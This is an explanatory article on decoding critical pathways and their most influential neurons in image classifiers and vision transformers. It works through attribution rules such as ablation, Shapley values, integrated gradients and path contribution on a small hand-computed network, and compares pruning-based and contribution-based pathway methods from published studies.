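# Decoding the input patterns behind a neural pathway and its most influential neuron

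## Neurons, pathways and the two decoding questions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parts. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes it through a series of layers and produces numbers, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Each layer consists of many computing units called neurons. Training sets the strengths of the connections between neurons, and nobody chooses by hand what any one neuron will respond to. Decoding is the attempt to find out, after training, which recognisable input pattern a given neuron or group of neurons represents.

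The idea of finding the inputs that drive a neuron comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins its survey of artificial networks with that experiment, and uses the neuroscientists' term "preferred stimuli" for the images that drive a cell. Artificial networks are easier to study than cats in one respect, because a researcher can read every neuron's output exactly, for any input, and can switch neurons off at will. That makes it practical to study the whole set of neurons behind one answer, as well as single neurons.

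### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. In many image networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For incoming numbers $u_1, \dots, u_n$, weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and bias $\beta$:

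$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1u_1 + \dots + w_nu_n + \beta), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation for that input. Here, a dead neuron is one whose activation is zero for the input under study, though it may be active for other inputs. (Engineers also use the phrase for neurons that output zero on every input.) In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) interpret a positive activation as a sign that a feature exists in the input, and a zero as a sign that the feature is missing.

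The word "neuron" is ambiguous in image networks. A convolutional layer applies each small set of weights at every position of the image, which produces a grid of activations called a channel. A neuron can mean either one position in that grid or the whole channel. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) counts by channel, as does much of the work on pathways. For VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier with thirteen convolutional layers, the paper gives about 4,000 numbers for a description by channel and about 13 million for one that also separates positions.

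The response is the single output number that someone wants to explain. It is usually the score of one class, though Khakzar and colleagues note that it could equally be the output of a hidden neuron inside a larger network. The score is the logit, the raw number before the network converts its scores into probabilities. One reason to prefer the logit to the probability is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, which reveals little about the class of interest (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, *Feature Visualization*).

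### A network small enough to compute by hand

The following network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and four neurons in two layers. All its biases are zero.

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

$$b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1), \qquad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_2 - 2a_1)$$

$$\text{response} = b_1 + b_2$$

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
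| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the input (2, 1), the sum inside $b_2$ is $2 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 2 = -2$, which ReLU turns into zero. So $b_2$ is dead, and the whole response of 2 comes through $b_1$. The neuron $a_2$ is alive, with activation 1, but its only outgoing connection leads to $b_2$. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.5 would raise $a_2$ but leave the response unchanged, so an active neuron need not have any influence on the response.

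Decoding is easy in a network this small. The neuron $b_1$ represents "$x_1$ is large". For positive inputs, $b_2$ represents "$x_2$ exceeds $x_1$", a pattern that is absent at (2, 1) and present at (1, 2). This fits the interpretation of a dead neuron as a missing feature. Real networks have the same components, but their inputs have many thousands of dimensions, and nobody can identify the pattern just by looking at the weights.

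### Paths and pathways

A path is a single chain of neurons from input to output, with one neuron per layer. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any connected set of hidden neurons. Such a path is "one-way" if it has at most one neuron in each layer and "multi-way" otherwise, "complete" if it has at least one neuron in every layer, and "activated" if all its neurons are positive for the input. An activated one-way complete path adds to the response the product of the weights along it times the input, plus a similar term for the biases. If any neuron on the path is inactive, the path adds nothing.

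The small network has three such chains. The weights multiply to 1 through $a_1$ and $b_1$, to $-2$ through $a_1$ and $b_2$, and to 2 through $a_2$ and $b_2$. At (2, 1), $b_2$ is dead, so the two chains through it contribute nothing and the remaining chain supplies the entire response, $1 \cdot 2 = 2$. At (1, 2), all three chains contribute, and their contributions of 1, $-2$ and 4 sum to the response of 3. Here $a_1$ raises the response by 1 through $b_1$ and lowers it by 2 through $b_2$.

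Three chains are easy to list, but a network of twelve layers with 128 neurons each and an input of 784 pixels has about $10^{28}$, according to Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*. Most work on image classifiers therefore uses a coarser unit, the pathway. Khakzar and colleagues define a pathway as a union of paths, or equivalently a sub-network that connects the input to the output. They write it as a list of ones and zeros, one entry per neuron, where a one means that the neuron belongs to the pathway. In the small network at (2, 1), the natural pathway is $\{a_1, b_1\}$, and its list, in the order $a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2$, is 1, 0, 1, 0.

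Sparsity is the share of neurons that a pathway leaves out. The pathway $\{a_1, b_1\}$ has a sparsity of 50%; at 90% sparsity, one neuron in ten stays. Papers use the word inconsistently. Wang and colleagues use it for the share of nodes that they keep, so a lower number means a smaller pathway. They report 13.51% for VGG-16, which Khakzar and colleagues cite as a sparsity of about 87%. That pathway keeps between 500 and 600 of roughly 4,000 channels, enough for the network to give the same top answer as before.

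### The two questions

The 2018 work by Wang and colleagues established that a small pathway can carry a network's answer to one image, but left open what the pathway represents. Three years later, Khakzar and colleagues took up this problem, which they called "pathway decoding", and posed two questions on their conference poster: "What pattern corresponds to each path?" and "What pattern corresponds to most important neuron in each path?" Here "path" means a pathway, the sub-network, rather than a single chain. Identifying the most important neuron is a separate problem, and the answer depends on the rule for crediting neurons with parts of the response.

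In the small network at (2, 1), the two questions have the same answer, because the pathway $\{a_1, b_1\}$ and each of its neurons stand for a large $x_1$. In a real classifier, the answers can differ. Khakzar and colleagues took a photograph that VGG-16 labels "fig", decoded the pathway behind that label, and got an image of figs. They then decoded the pathway's top neuron in the last convolutional layer and got a bird's eye, which they judged highly relevant to the photograph.

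The procedure is part of the explanation. To decode the pathway, Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to the pathway's neurons and looked for input that raises the "fig" score. To decode the neuron, they used the entire network and looked for input that raises that neuron's activation, regardless of the effect on the "fig" score. The same input need not maximise both.

A pathway's size also matters, because each of its neurons may represent only part of what the whole pathway represents. Lim and colleagues show this on a picture of a fox by varying how many neurons per layer a path may include. A broader path gives an overall explanation of the prediction, while separate narrower paths pick out components such as the eyes and ears. A pathway's pattern should get closer to that of a single neuron as the pathway narrows.

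Another reason is that neurons can inhibit as well as excite. Liu and colleagues describe a well-known car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, another image classifier. Wheel features below and window features above excite it, and the same features in the opposite positions inhibit it. Decoding only a wheel neuron would identify the wheel but miss this arrangement. The wheel neuron also can't be labeled as evidence for or against a car, because it acts as both, depending on where the wheel is and which chain carries the signal. The small network has a simple version of this at (1, 2), where $a_1$ increases the response through $b_1$ and reduces it through $b_2$.

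Such opposing effects can hide a neuron. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and examined a first-layer neuron that was highly active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". Many of the 16,384 chains from that neuron to the score were about as strong as when the neuron had a large effect on the scores for "8" or "9", but the positive and negative chains cancelled. A ranking by net effect would put this neuron near the bottom, so its pattern would never be chosen for decoding. Liu and colleagues chose the neuron because its activity and its effect were poorly correlated, so the case proves that such cancellation occurs but is little evidence of how common it is.

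### One input or a whole class

"The pathway for a fig" can mean the pathway behind the network's response to one photograph of figs, or to figs in general. Wang and colleagues use the first meaning, as do Khakzar and colleagues, whose poster defines a critical pathway as one "for a single input".

Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, build class pathways from the pathways of single images. They extract a pathway of neurons and connections for each training image, then take the union over all correctly classified images of a class. To compare two classes, they divide the number of connections in both unions by the number in at least one. In LeNet, an early network for handwritten digits, the average over pairs of classes is about 0.5. The digit 1 is the most distinctive, with an average of about 0.35 against the other digits,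 while 5 and 8 overlap at 0.6, probably because their shapes are alike. Class pathways therefore differ, but each shares a good part of its connections with other classes. They are also far larger than the pathway of a single image, because a union keeps every connection that any image needed, including connections needed only for unusual images.

In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) instead average over the images in a class. They scored each channel of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, by its average activation on a class and by how strongly the class score depends on it. They kept 52 of the 512 channels in each of the last six convolutional layers, and every channel in the lower layers, reasoning that edges and colours serve all classes. The reduced network could still be used to test whether an image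 belonged to its class. It recognised 98.6% of the images that did and wrongly accepted 11.0% of those that did not. When Yu and colleagues visualised the three leading channels for "cat", all three showed cat patterns. Such agreement is easier to get for a class than for a single picture, because averaging over many cats removes what is peculiar to any one of them.

Averaging can remove considerable information. Wang and colleagues grouped images of the same class by their individual pathways. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one group contained side views of the fish lying horizontally, another contained squatting anglers with their catch, and a third contained mostly awkward cases, including a rotated picture. Paid raters compared these groupings with groupings based on the activations of the network's last pooling layer. They found the pathway groups more consistent in 52% of comparisons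 and the activation groups more consistent in 22%. The pathway for one input thus carries information about pose and layout that the label "tench" does not, and decoding it can in principle recover an angler as well as a fish.

### Two ways to name a pattern

There are two ways to find out what a neuron or pathway stands for. One can collect real inputs that activate it strongly and look for what they have in common, or synthesise an image from scratch that activates it as strongly as possible. Real images are easy to recognise and can show the full range of things that activate a neuron, from weakly to strongly. But they also contain things that are irrelevant to the neuron's response. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible, and that the usual practice of inspecting the nine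 strongest images may show only one of several kinds of thing that activate it. A synthesised image helps to separate causes from things that merely occur with them, but it typically shows only one extreme example. Olah and colleagues therefore used both methods, and pushed the synthesis towards varied results. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the varied images showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The second decoding question then has several answers, and the neuron's visualisations alone do not show which of them applied to a given photograph.

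## Choosing the pathway and its most influential neuron

Choosing a pathway or its most influential neuron to decode usually requires a rule for crediting each neuron with part of the response. Researchers use several such rules, which agree when neurons act independently but can disagree when neurons inhibit or replace one another, which happens even in the four-neuron network of the previous section.

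Most of the rules work on one layer at a time. Let the layer have $N$ neurons with activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and let $f(a_1, \dots, a_N)$ be the response that the later layers compute from them. For the first layer of the small network,

$$f(a_1, a_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_2 - 2a_1).$$

As before, the input (2, 1) gives $a_1 = 2$, $a_2 = 1$, a dead $b_2$ and a response of 2.

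### Switching a neuron off

The most direct rule is exact ablation: set one neuron to zero, recompute the later layers and record how far the response falls.

$$c_j = f(a_1, \dots, a_j, \dots, a_N) - f(a_1, \dots, 0, \dots, a_N)$$

In the small network at (2, 1), switching off $a_1$ lowers $b_1$ from 2 to 0. It also removes the inhibition on $b_2$, whose sum rises from $-2$ to 2. The response stays at 2, so $a_1$ scores zero. Switching off $a_2$ alone doesn't change the response either. But switching off both neurons reduces the response to zero, so the layer matters even though each of its neurons scores zero.

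The problem also occurs in large networks. Liu and colleagues cite work on language models in which ablating one attention head (a component that moves information between words) often causes other heads to compensate. A head can then make a large direct contribution even though ablating it has almost no net effect.

Exact ablation is also slow, since it needs a separate run of the network for every neuron. A first-order Taylor expansion avoids this. It estimates the effect of setting $a_j$ to zero from the slope of the response at the recorded activations:

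$$c_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

This is activation times gradient, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. Khakzar and colleagues take the absolute value of this product and call the method NeuronMCT, for "marginal contribution Taylor". The channel scores that Yu and colleagues used for whole classes are related to this method.

At (2, 1), the gradient for $a_1$ is 1, all of it through $b_1$, and the gradient for $a_2$ is 0. The scores are therefore 2 and 0. The score of 2 is wrong as an estimate of ablation, because ablating $a_1$ has zero effect. The gradient describes only small changes, so it doesn't account for $b_2$, which becomes active only once $a_1$ has fallen below 1. But scores of 2 and 0 describe how the unaltered network reached its answer better than 0 and 0 would, since the response did come through $a_1$.

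### Averaging over combinations

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, deals with compensation by ablating neurons in every possible combination. For each set $C$ of other neurons in the layer, one switches on only the neurons in $C$ and measures how much the response rises when neuron $j$ joins them. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these increases:

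$$c_j = \sum_{C \not\ni j} \frac{|C|!\,(N-|C|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl(f(C \cup \{j\}) - f(C)\bigr).$$

Here $f(C)$ is the response with the neurons in $C$ at their recorded activations and the rest at zero. If we switch on the neurons in random order, the weight is the probability that the neurons switched on before $j$ are exactly those in $C$. Khakzar and colleagues print $N$ instead of $N!$ in the denominator. This is a misprint, since the weights would then not sum to one in a layer of more than two neurons, but it doesn't affect their proof that a dead neuron has a Shapley value of zero. A dead neuron's activation is zero, so switching it on never changes the response, and every difference in the sum is zero whatever the weights.

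In the small network, $a_1$ and $a_2$ can be added in only two orders. Whichever comes first raises the response from 0 to 2, and the other then adds nothing, so each neuron averages 1. The rule thus credits $a_2$ with the response it would produce if $a_1$ were absent, although at (2, 1) it produces none. This is a drawback for decoding, where the aim is to find the pattern behind this particular response, though it may be useful for other purposes.

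A layer of $N$ neurons has $2^{N-1}$ combinations for each neuron. With 512 channels, that is more than $10^{153}$, so nobody computes the exact value for a real layer.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a cheaper rule with some of the same properties. One scales the whole layer from zero up to its recorded activations in small steps, averages each neuron's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the activation:

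$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}(\alpha a_1, \dots, \alpha a_N)\, d\alpha.$$

The starting point, called the baseline, is zero here and represents the absence of any feature. Khakzar and colleagues argue that zero is a better baseline for neurons than for pixels, because a zero activation in a ReLU network represents a missing feature, while a black pixel may not. Their version, NeuronIntGrad, uses 50 steps.

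The scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the difference between the response and what the response would be with the whole layer at zero:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j = f(a_1, \dots, a_N) - f(0, \dots, 0).$$

Khakzar and colleagues' formula scales $a_j$ but doesn't specify what happens to the other neurons in the layer. If the others stay at their recorded activations, the integral is the exact effect of ablating neuron $j$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the scores need not sum to the total change in output. The method relies on completeness, which requires scaling all the neurons in the layer together.

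Scaling the small network's first layer at (2, 1) keeps $a_1$ at twice $a_2$, so $b_2$ stays dead. The gradients are 1 and 0 at every step, and the scores are 2 and 0. The table gives the signed results at both inputs.

| Rule | $a_1$ at (2, 1) | $a_2$ at (2, 1) | $a_1$ at (1, 2) | $a_2$ at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Activation times gradient | 2 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
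| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

All four rules rank $a_2$ first at (1, 2), but at (2, 1) two rank $a_1$ first and the other two give a tie. So "the most influential neuron" is defined only relative to a particular rule.

Activation times gradient and integrated gradients agree in this table only because the small network has no biases. Suppose $b_2$ had a bias of 1. At (2, 1) its sum would be $-1$, so it would still be dead, the response would still be 2, and activation times gradient would still give scores of 2 and 0. But integrated gradients averages the gradient as the layer grows from zero, and the sum inside $b_2$ is then $1 - 2\alpha$, which is positive for the first half of the way. The average gradient is 0 for $a_1$ and 1 for $a_2$, so the scores are 0 and 1. On the same input, a researcher would therefore decode $a_1$ if using activation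 times gradient, but $a_2$ if using integrated gradients.

NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad also rank neurons differently because of how they handle sign. NeuronMCT takes absolute values, so a neuron that lowers the response by 1 ranks the same as one that raises it by 1. NeuronIntGrad keeps the sign and selects the highest scores, so strongly inhibiting neurons rank last.

### Passing relevance backwards

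Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the response and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the basic version. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ divides it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}} R_k,$$

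where $w_{jk}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. At (1, 2), $b_2$ has a relevance of 2 and received $-2$ from $a_1$ and 4 from $a_2$, so it hands back $-2$ and 4. The neuron $a_1$ also gets 1 from $b_1$, which makes $-1$ in total. These are the scores that integrated gradients gives.

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) used relevance to build pathways for software testing. They called the most relevant neurons in each layer a critical decision path. When they masked the outputs of these neurons, 98.9% of predictions changed on average. The predictions therefore depended on those neurons, but this kind of test does not show whether the neurons would have been enough on their own to produce the same predictions.

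### Comparing neurons in different layers

Finding the most influential neuron in a whole pathway requires comparing scores from different layers. Khakzar and colleagues do this directly, with a single ranking for the entire network. They argue that ablation scores are comparable because each measures a change in the same response, so all have the same unit. For integrated gradients, they appeal to completeness.

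Completeness gives every layer the same total score only if setting any layer to zero leaves the same response, and biases can prevent that. In the variant of the small network with a bias of 1 in $b_2$, setting the first layer to zero leaves a response of 1, while setting the second layer to zero leaves 0, so the first layer's scores add up to 1 and the second layer's to 2. The scores still have a common unit, but they are shares of different totals.

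A network-wide ranking also tends to favour neurons in narrow layers, because their layer's total influence is split among fewer neurons. For the same total, a neuron's average share is 1/64 in a layer of 64 neurons and 1/512 in a layer of 512. Choosing the most influential neuron within a layer avoids both problems. Khakzar and colleagues did this for decoding, taking the top neuron of the last convolutional layer.

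### Searching for a small sub-network

Another approach is to skip the crediting of neurons and search for a small set that reproduces the response. This is the pruning objective. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the response to the input $x$, and let $m$ be a list of ones and zeros, one per neuron, that multiplies the activations. The task is then

$$\min_{m}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le \kappa.$$

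The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the pruned network's response is from the original network's. The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, $\|m\|_0$ is the number of neurons kept, and $\kappa$ is the maximum number allowed.

The smallest set of neurons able to produce the answer may differ from the set that did produce it, as the small network shows. At (2, 1), keeping $\{a_1, b_1\}$ gives a response of 2. Keeping $\{a_2, b_2\}$ instead removes $a_1$, so the sum inside $b_2$ becomes $2 \cdot 1 - 0 = 2$ and the response is again 2. No single neuron can produce this response, so both two-neuron sets are as small as possible, and both satisfy the pruning objective perfectly. But $b_2$ was dead in the original network, and $a_2$ had no influence on the response. Anyone who decoded $\{a_2, b_2\}$ would wrongly conclude that the network had reacted to a large $x_2$ rather than a large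 $x_1$.

Khakzar and colleagues object to pruning mainly because removing an active neuron changes the sums in the next layer, so some neurons that were dead can become active and carry the response. They regard the resulting pathway as artificial because it does not reflect how the network encoded the input.

To show how bad a solution can be, they built a greedy algorithm that deliberately finds irrelevant pathways. It scores every neuron by the absolute value of activation times gradient, removes the neuron with the lowest nonzero score, recomputes everything and repeats until the pathway is small enough. Each removed neuron hardly matters, so the response stays close to the original. Because the algorithm skips scores of zero, it keeps dead neurons until they become active, while an ordinary pruning method would remove them first. In the small network at (2, 1), it can only remove $a_1$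 or $b_1$ first, and removing $a_1$ activates $b_2$.

Nobody would use that algorithm in earnest. Distillation-guided routing, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a serious attempt at the same objective. Trying every possible list of ones and zeros is hopeless, so the method gives each channel a gate, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that multiplies the channel's output, and adjusts the gates by gradient descent for one image at a time:

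$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(\Phi(x),\, \Phi(x;\, \lambda \odot a)\bigr) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|.$$

The loss term keeps the gated network's output close to that of the original, which is the "distillation" in the name. The second term, an L1 penalty, penalizes every open gate and drives many of them to exactly zero. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two. Wang, Su and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16 and, in the supplementary material to their paper, to two other image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

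The L1 penalty does not remove the ambiguity. In the small network at (2, 1), the pathways $\{a_1, b_1\}$ and $\{a_2, b_2\}$ both reproduce the response with two gates at 1 and two at 0, so their penalties are equal. The choice between them depends on where the search begins. If all gates start at 1, the response is already correct and $b_2$ is dead. Closing the gates on $a_2$ and $b_2$ lowers the penalty and leaves the response unchanged, so the search closes them and keeps $\{a_1, b_1\}$.

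Now suppose the gates start at 0.2 for $a_1$, 0.9 for $a_2$ and 0.5 for the other two. The sum inside $b_2$ is $2 \cdot 0.9 - 2 \cdot 0.4 = 1$, so $b_2$ is active at the start of the search. The response is 0.7, well short of 2, and opening the gate on $a_1$ would lower it further by inhibiting $b_2$. Gradient descent therefore closes the gate on $a_1$ and opens the one on $a_2$, moving towards $\{a_2, b_2\}$.

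### Keeping the neurons that contribute

Instead of pruning, Khakzar and colleagues propose computing every neuron's contribution and keeping the neurons that score above a threshold. For 90% sparsity, the threshold is set to keep one neuron in ten. In the small network at (2, 1), both NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad give $a_1$ and $b_1$ scores of 2 and the other two neurons scores of 0. At 50% sparsity, both methods therefore select the correct pathway, $\{a_1, b_1\}$.

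A dead neuron can't enter such a pathway if the threshold is above zero, because both formulas multiply by the activation. But the procedure doesn't check whether the selected neurons reproduce the response when they run alone. Setting the rest to zero may still activate dead neurons outside the pathway or deprive neurons inside it of input they need. For some purposes, Khakzar and colleagues therefore hold the neurons outside the pathway at their recorded activations, which leaves every sum in the network unchanged.

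### How often pruning picks dead neurons

Khakzar and colleagues compared the methods using a VGG-16 network and 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 90% sparsity, about 69% of the neurons that the greedy algorithm selected had been dead in the original network. The algorithm was designed to exploit the leeway in the pruning objective, so this percentage is mainly a measure of that leeway.

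In distillation-guided routing, the selected pathway depended heavily on the gates' starting values, which Wang and colleagues had not discussed. When all gates started at 1, as in the 2018 work, about 8% of the selected neurons had been dead. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the pathways differed much more from the set of originally active neurons. The pruning methods also selected dead neurons at 80% and 99% sparsity.

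The dead-neuron count is evidence against pruning, but it does not support the contribution methods, because they cannot select dead neurons.

Khakzar and colleagues also measured the overlap between pathways with the Jaccard similarity, as Qiu and colleagues did, but counted neurons instead of connections. The pathways from routing with gates started at 1 overlapped considerably with those from NeuronIntGrad, while the pathways from routing with random gates did not. Khakzar and colleagues take this to explain why Wang and colleagues found meaningful pathways in 2018. Wang and colleagues' search started from the original network and stayed close to it, so it kept roughly the neurons that contribute most. Khakzar and colleagues later decoded images from the pathways and found the same split between methods.

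This makes the 2018 results more trustworthy than the objection to pruning might suggest, though the reason has little to do with the objective. It also means that researchers who present a pruned pathway should report how the search started and how many of the pathway's neurons were dead beforehand.

NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad also selected partly different pathways, but the overlap grew towards the final layers. A neuron near the output has fewer layers after it in which gradients can change between zero and the recorded activations. The choice between these two rules should therefore matter less for decoding a late neuron than an early one.

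### One neuron per layer in vision transformers

A network-wide threshold can leave some layers with no neurons. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind distillation-guided routing, aims to keep at least one neuron in every layer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through a stack of similar layers, each with an attention module and a small feed-forward network. The neurons in this work are the outputs of the first half of each feed-forward network, and most of the models have 3,072 per layer.

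The group first scored neurons one at a time and kept the top five for each image. They tested two transformers with nearly identical designs, whose training ended on ImageNet. ViT-B-16 learned from labelled images from the start, while MAE-B-16 began with self-supervised training. The two models' top neurons had almost opposite distributions across the layers. Ranking neurons individually can therefore favour a few layers, and those layers can differ between similar networks. The group also computed each score by scaling one neuron while holding the others fixed, which is equivalent to exact ablation and has the same weakness when other neurons compensate.

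Their remedy, the joint attribution score, rates a set of neurons from different layers together. For $M$ neurons with recorded values $\bar{w}_1, \dots, \bar{w}_M$ and $F$ the predicted probability of the correct class,

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{M} \bar{w}_n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{M} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar{w}_1, \dots, \alpha \bar{w}_M)}{\partial w_l}\, d\alpha.$$

The search tries every neuron in the first layer and keeps the one with the highest score. It then tries every neuron in the second layer together with the one already kept, and so on to the last layer, which produces a chain with one neuron per layer. Since the search never revises an earlier choice, it may miss the best chain.

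The formula resembles integrated gradients, but the two sums run independently, so each neuron's value also multiplies the gradients of all the others. Suppose two neurons have values 1 and 10 and constant gradients 2 and 0. Integrated gradients would give $1 \cdot 2 + 10 \cdot 0 = 2$, which is the actual change in the output when both neurons go from zero to their recorded values. The joint attribution score gives $(1 + 10)(2 + 0) = 22$. A neuron with a large value can therefore raise the score even if it has no effect on the output. The score works as a search criterion, but it doesn't measure the pathway's share of the response.

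The case for it has to rest on experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, or doubled them, and measured the change in classification accuracy on ImageNet. They compared their chains with chains of the most active neuron in each layer and with chains from an earlier method, Influence Pattern, which multiplies the gradients from one neuron to the next. The table gives the change in percentage points, first for removal and then for doubling.

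| Model | Most active neurons | Influence Pattern | Joint attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 / −0.33 | −0.50 / +0.46 | −2.40 / +2.04 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 / −0.45 | −1.24 / +0.83 | −3.81 / +3.06 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 / −0.86 | −1.41 / +1.12 | −5.28 / +5.02 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 / −1.00 | −15.67 / +4.15 | −26.50 / +7.28 |

In ViT-L-32, removing 24 of about 98,000 neurons lowered accuracy by more than five points, while removing the 24 most active ones did not lower it at all. This is strong evidence that activation alone is a poor guide to influence. The gains from doubling are less impressive than they look, because the search uses the correct label to find neurons that favour it, so strengthening them should help. For the same reason, the method cannot improve predictions on unlabelled images.

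The size of the score is also of little use for comparing models. The average score was 1.0086 in ViT-L-32 and 0.0095 in MAE-B-16, yet removal did five times as much damage in MAE-B-16.

For each class, Wang, Liu and colleagues then identified the neurons chosen most often across 40 images, kept only those in each layer, and tested the pruned network on ten other images of the class. Accuracy was 54.1% with five neurons kept in each of the twelve layers and all other feed-forward neurons set to zero. They conclude that most neurons are redundant. But the kept neurons were specific to the test image's class, so the pruning itself gave the network information about the correct answer. Keeping the five most active neurons instead gave 53.2%, so the joint score had only a slight advantage in this test. Its advantage is clear when a few neurons are removed from a single image's chain.

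### Scoring whole chains

Liu and colleagues credit chains of neurons directly, and derive the contributions of single neurons from them. Their method, Complete Path Contribution, starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. For a chain that passes through neuron $i_l$ in layer $l$, with activation $A^l_{i_l}$, from the input in layer 0 to the output in layer $L$,

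$$C_{i_0, i_1, \dots, i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\, \frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

Each factor measures how strongly one neuron on the chain responds to the one before it. Their product is the effect of a small step from the baseline towards the input through this chain alone, and the integral adds up the effects of all the steps. The contributions of all chains sum to the difference between the responses to $x$ and $x'$. A neuron's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the chains that pass through it.

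In the small network at the input (1, 2), with a baseline of (0, 0), the three chains contribute 1, $-2$ and 4. The neuron $a_1$ gets $1 - 2 = -1$ and $a_2$ gets 4. In the second layer, $b_1$ gets 1 and $b_2$ gets $-2 + 4 = 2$. Both layers add up to 3. Because the baseline is an input and not a layer of zeros, the contributions in every layer add up to the same total, even in networks with biases, which removes one obstacle to comparing layers.

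Dead neurons contribute nothing when the reference is zero activation, but they can contribute when the reference is another input. In the earlier variant where $b_2$ has a bias of 1, $b_2$ has an activation of 1 at the baseline (0, 0) and is dead at (2, 1). Path contribution credits it with $-1$, because its drop from 1 to 0 lowers the response relative to the baseline.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is equivalent to "influence paths", which other researchers defined in 2020. They add a proof that contributions sum at every level, from chains to neurons to the whole output, and a way to find the strongest chains.

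Liu and colleagues also compare the formula with removing chains, using a toy network with two inputs that computes $a + b - ab$. The product $ab$ needs both inputs, so it depends on two of the network's four chains. At $a = b = 1$ the output is 1. Removing either of these two chains eliminates the whole product, so the removal method gives each a score of $-1$, and the four chains' scores sum to 0. Keeping one chain at a time gives each of the two a score of 0, and the sum is 2. Path contribution gives each $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, the same as the Shapley value, and the sum is 1, which equals the output. The match with the Shapley value holds for simple multiplicative networks like this one, and they do not claim it in general.

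### Finding the strongest chains

A sum over $10^{28}$ chains is of little use unless we can find the large terms without computing all of them. Liu and colleagues do this with a best-first search that builds chains from the input onwards. For every unfinished chain, the search computes an upper limit on how much any completion could contribute, and it always extends the chain with the highest limit. When a finished chain's exact contribution exceeds every remaining limit, it must be the strongest one left, so the search returns it. The search continues until it has returned $k$ chains.

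At (1, 2) in the small network, a chain that has reached $a_1$ can contribute at most 2 in absolute value, and one that has reached $a_2$ can contribute at most 4. The search extends the chain at $a_2$, finds a complete chain that contributes exactly 4, and returns it without extending the chain at $a_1$.

The limits are harder to compute in a real network, because the gradients change between the baseline and the input. The search computes a separate limit for each step of the integral and adds them, which keeps the total from becoming too loose. On the 12-layer network with that many chains, the search found the top 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop, but memory use peaked at 80 GB, more than twice what the machine had. The search is not guaranteed to be fast in the worst case. For GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, storing the gradients between a single pair of layers would take 2.5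 TB. For now, the method is therefore practical at the level of single neurons only in small networks.

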